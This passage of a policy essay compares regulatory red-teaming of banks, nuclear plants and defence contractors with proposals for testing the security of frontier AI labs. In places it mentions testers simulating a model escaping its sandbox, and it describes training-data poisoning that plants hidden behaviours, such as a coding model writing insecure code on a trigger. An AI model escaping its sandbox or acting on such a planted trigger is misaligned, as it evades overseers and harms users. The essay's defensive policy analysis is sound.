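The active attack has to last at least 12 weeks and follow at least three scenarios. One scenario can be an imagined future threat rather than one based on current intelligence. At an AI lab, the testers could use it to act as a model trying to escape its sandbox. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they have time to examine the next layer of defence. The guidance in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) requires the summary they submit to record any such help. Without that record, a reader could think the testers broke in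 unaided.

The testers report within four weeks of ending the attack. The defenders then write their own report, and both sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. Once the authority accepts the two reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the staff responsible for the repair and the risk of leaving the flaw unrepaired.

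Government staff called test managers follow each test and receive weekly updates. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test. A bank is likely to speak more openly to someone who isn't also judging whether it has broken the rules.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that if a large bank breaks the rules of the test, the ECB can end the test and order a new one, or refuse to certify it. The certificate confirms only that the bank carried out the test properly, so a bank could lose control of its most important systems to the testers and still receive one. This gives banks less reason to arrange an easy test. An AI lab would also need to know that a successful attack would not count against its certification before it let a red team try its hardest.

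### Shared suppliers and slow schedules

European law also offers a way around cloud providers' refusal to let customers attack shared systems. Several financial firms that use the same provider can join a pooled test. If an ordinary test could harm the provider's other customers, the provider can hire the outside testers itself, under the direction of one of the firms. At least one scenario must include the provider's own systems. A group of AI labs could ask Amazon or Microsoft for a similar test, but the labs would have to trust one another with findings about their shared supplier.

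The European timetable would suit a lab less well. If a lab changed 10% of its components a month, the faster rate in the simple model of ageing results, only about 2% of its network would still be as tested after the three years between tests. Even at 2% a month, the share would be 48%. The repair plan can also arrive 18 weeks or more after the attack ends, by which time the faster lab would have changed about a third of its network. DORA lets an authority shorten the three-year interval, and a regulator of AI labs would probably have to do so.

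### What the bank tests have found

Regulators once shared CBEST findings only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish an annual summary without naming anyone. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, and much of it could describe the federal agencies and infrastructure operators that CISA attacked:

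- Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders.
- Administrators and automated programs had more access than they needed.
- Some firms had not separated the systems where they develop software from the ones their customers use.
- Poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms had trouble detecting stolen data on its way out.
- Some help desks barely checked who was calling, so an attacker could talk them into giving access.

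These results are some of the best evidence that the government's findings apply to private companies. Large banks can pay for skilled staff, have a strong commercial reason to keep thieves out and are closely supervised, yet they still leave passwords in shared folders. Public ownership and low government pay therefore can't be the main reasons for such weaknesses.

The summary reports 469 successful attack techniques across the year's tests, or about 36 per test. Testers could have used many techniques successfully without reaching their main target, so this total can't show how many firms lost control of an important service. The summary also doesn't give the number of firms that had each weakness.

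It is also unclear how much the tests have improved security. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. Firms may repair the flaws that testers find and then create similar ones elsewhere. But the tested firms also change from year to year, so a firm that has improved may not appear in the next summary. Regulators could settle much of this by publishing how firms perform in their second and third tests.

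Firms' self-ratings from the same year support the case for real attacks over questionnaires. The firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every category. Those ratings may have been fair, since knowing who might attack is a different skill from stopping them. But a regulator that had only the ratings would have had little idea that passwords were kept in spreadsheets.

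The Bank of England now strongly encourages firms to change testers between tests, and its staff will question those that don't. The federal agency's experience with its own red team suggests that AI labs should change testers too.

### Nuclear plants and defence contractors

The United States also tests private companies, but not in a way that closely matches the European bank tests. Two of its programmes illustrate choices that the designers of a scheme for AI labs would face.

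In 2005 Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold mock armed attacks at nuclear power plants at least once every three years. Most of these plants belong to companies. A trained team tries to reach and disable equipment that keeps the reactor safe, while the plant's guards try to stop it and the commission's staff judge the result. The commission publishes only general results, because the details could help a real attacker.

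The plants show that a government can make private owners accept a realistic mock attack as a condition of staying in business. They also show how a tester's independence can suffer. In 2004 GAO pointed out that the industry had chosen the security company Wackenhut, which also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, to manage the mock attackers. Wackenhut therefore had a reason to let its own guards win.

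The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requires many contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to show that they meet 110 security requirements. An approved assessor usually checks them every three years, and government staff assess those at the top level. The programme is mostly an audit, so it can cover far more companies than red teams could, but it can miss weaknesses that a red team might find.

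| Programme | Who carries out the test | How often | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Accredited companies that the firm hires | When a regulator and the firm arrange one | Live systems under a simulated attack |
| DORA | Outside testers for the largest banks; sometimes internal staff elsewhere | At least every three years | Live systems under a simulated attack |
| US nuclear exercises | Mock attackers, with the regulator as judge | At least every three years | Guards' response to an armed attack |
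| Pentagon contractor certification | Approved or government assessors, depending on the level | Usually every three years | Whether required controls are in place |

The main lesson of the certification scheme for AI labs is how a government can compel companies it doesn't own. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from companies that lack a certificate, so it doesn't need a general power over their networks. This gives it influence only over labs that want defence contracts.

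### What the law requires of AI labs in late 2026

Governments have paid more attention to testing what AI models can do than to testing how well companies protect them. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for assessing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, under an executive order signed on 2 June. The framework invites labs to take part before they release a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that officials and companies were also working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

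A test of a model's hacking ability can't show whether someone could steal the model. If evaluators find that a model can break into a well-defended company, the lab knows that the model's weights would be dangerous if stolen, but not whether someone could reach them with a contractor's login. A red team could answer that question without running the model. The two kinds of test are still connected, because a lab should protect its most dangerous models most carefully.

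The United States briefly required companies to tell the government how they protected their training runs and weights, a duty described in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield expected stricter and more detailed rules to follow, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the duty in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the most direct American rules. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

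SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require a red-team test. A lab could comply by describing modest defences and maintaining them. It can also black out parts of the published description to protect trade secrets or security. The rules on reporting incidents have a larger gap. A lab must report a theft of model weights to the state if it results in death or injury, but that category doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The thief might have the model for a year before anyone could link an injury to it.

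The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure that holds them. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. The code's measures include frequent red-teaming of networks and buildings, and outside reviews where a company lacks the necessary expertise. Companies can use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives.

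The code also goes further than SB 53 on theft. A company that signs it should report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, but it still has to obey the AI Act and can choose another way to show that it does.

The code comes closest to requiring the kind of test that banks undergo. The main difference is who controls the test. Under the code, a lab can use its own red team, decide what the team may attack and judge the results, whereas the ECB approves a large bank's plan, follows the attack every week and can order a repeat. The reporting rules in California and the EU also depend on the lab noticing a theft.

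### The proposal for government-led red teams

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the US government organise such tests itself. Their main concern is tampering that makes a model work badly or serve the attacker's interests. They cite an experiment by Anthropic's researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. A tampered coding model might, for example, write insecure software only when it recognised an American company's code.

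Two groups would divide the testing because few people are expert in both network intrusion and attacks on machine learning. Teams from US intelligence agencies would try to break into a lab's training data, computers and development tools. Specialist companies would separately try to corrupt a model, starting from various levels of access that an attacker might have gained.

The second group would work on copies of the lab's systems, since a mistake during a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars of computing. The testers would begin with full access and complete knowledge of the defences. In later rounds they would have less of both, until the defenders could reliably catch them. This should show the lab how much protection it needs, but Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that a copy is realistic enough. They also don't know how to test attacks made early in training,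 because later training may remove the planted behaviour.

Splitting the work between two teams leaves untested whether a real attacker could complete both steps. One team might show that it can change a single folder of training data, while the other shows that it can corrupt a model if it controls ten folders. The organisers could test the steps together by giving the second team a copy of exactly what the first team reached, much as Pentagon red teams hand their access to the team playing the enemy.

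Participation would grow in stages:

| Stage | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Pilot | One or two labs that volunteer |
| Second year | Two or three more volunteers |
| Third year | Possibly all frontier developers with large enough federal contracts or official status as critical infrastructure |

Banerjee and Aarne name five frontier developers in a related proposal for sharing threat information: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three to five of them could therefore be taking part voluntarily by the second year. A requirement to take part would matter mainly for labs that did not volunteer and for volunteers that wanted to leave after a bad result. A lab could avoid the requirement by giving up its federal contracts, unless the government had designated it as critical infrastructure.

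The precedent for the plan to test AI labs is Eligible Receiver, the Pentagon's 1997 exercise. It is a good example of using a shocking result to win support for reform, but a poor precedent for testing private companies because the NSA's team mostly attacked the Pentagon's own computers. The schemes for testing banks are much closer to the proposal. Like the plan, the European scheme moved from voluntary to compulsory testing, but this took nine years from the first Dutch framework, compared with three in the plan.

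### Other proposals from autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's plan would compel labs to undergo testing from the start, while Banerjee and Aarne would first run a two-year pilot with volunteers. The most confident labs are likely to volunteer first, a problem that a law avoids. But a law would have to specify how to test a lab's network, and a pilot would help with that. A law that required only "outside testing" could leave security untested, because evaluators who examine a model don't automatically have the skills or permission to attack the computers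 that store it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but the security work OpenAI announced that autumn was voluntary. It included a sprint in which an outside firm, Cathedral, would attack OpenAI's defences. A company can start such a test within weeks, without waiting for Congress or security clearances. But OpenAI chose the tester, and nobody outside the company can insist on a retest. The three approaches could work together. A lab could use its own tests to find and fix the obvious flaws, so that the few available government testers could look for harder ones.

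### Access to private secrets

A lab has good reason to hesitate before letting an intelligence agency into its network. A team that gains access to the model weights could copy them for its own government. It might also read customers' conversations or research that the lab keeps from its competitors. An agency that spies on foreign computers might prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret for its own use.

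The bank schemes reduce these risks by limiting the state's direct involvement. Private, insured testers carry out the attack under contract, and in the EU they must securely delete any passwords they collect. Officials can receive reports that omit sensitive details. At an AI lab, testers could target a dummy weight file instead of the real one.

These protections would weaken one of the main arguments for a government team, its knowledge of how foreign states attack. A lab could keep some of that benefit if an agency briefed private testers on current threats but stayed out of the network. The testers might still lack the agency's best methods, but a government team might not use those in a test either. Private testers with a government briefing seem the better choice for a first pilot because a lab is more likely to agree to them.

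### Reports that could help thieves

A report explaining how to reach a lab's weights would be almost as useful to a thief as to the lab, so Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies.

Classifying the report could keep it from the people who need it. Many engineers at an AI lab have no security clearance, and some are foreign citizens who would struggle to get one. A manager might know that a server was vulnerable but be unable to tell the engineer responsible for it. The government could instead classify only what the test revealed about foreign attackers' methods and give the lab an ordinary confidential account of its own flaws. That account would also become less useful to a thief once the lab had repaired the flaws.

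Anonymity is another problem, because there are so few labs. The Bank of England can hide a firm among 13, but if a pilot has one participant, readers will know where its lessons came from. Even with five, mentioning a particular chip or cloud provider might identify the lab. The organisers could wait until several labs had taken part before publishing, or combine the lessons with those from tests of cloud companies. They would have to send urgent warnings sooner, and accept that some readers would guess the source.

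The public also can't tell whether a secret testing programme is rigorous. Each year, the government could publish the number of tests, the number of labs whose dummy files the testers reached, and the number of flaws still open at the next test. These figures would reveal little to a thief, though with only a few labs, the government might have to publish totals over several years instead.

### Capture and the shortage of testers

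David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. A large lab could afford an annual red-team test that would strain a small competitor, and might support the requirement partly for that reason. The EU's bank rules limit this danger by exempting most smaller firms, and an AI rule could apply only to companies with models above a high capability threshold. A small company above the threshold would still have to pay for the test, but losing its weights would be as dangerous as losing a large company's.

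Testers can also be captured by the labs they test. A security firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, and the lab can favour firms that write gentle reports. Accrediting testers, changing them and requiring any pressure on them to be reported all help. It would help more if the regulator assigned the tester and the lab only paid. The bank schemes don't go that far. If a regulator did assign testers, a lab would reasonably want the right to reject a firm that also worked for a competitor.

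The shortage of testers is harder to solve. The Pentagon's red teams already can't meet demand, and even Europe's bank regulators expected qualified testers to be hard to find. Their rules call for a team manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each, but let firms hire less qualified people in exceptional circumstances if the firms manage the extra risk.

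A small testing programme for AI labs would need few people compared with the bank tests. Three testers attacking for 12 weeks, the European minimum, do about three-quarters of a person-year of work. If the 80 banking groups spread their tests evenly over three years, they would need at least about 20 person-years of such work annually. Testing five AI labs every year on the same terms would add fewer than four.

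But the European minimum is far too small to imitate the attackers that AI labs worry about most. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years, five times the minimum for all the bank tests in a year combined. Bank tests may use larger teams than the minimum, and testers can save effort by starting with access that a state would have to gain for itself. Even so, a programme that copied the banks' rules could give five labs clean reports without showing that any of them could stop a state. For the first government-led tests, spending several person-years on one lab would be better than dividing the same people among five.
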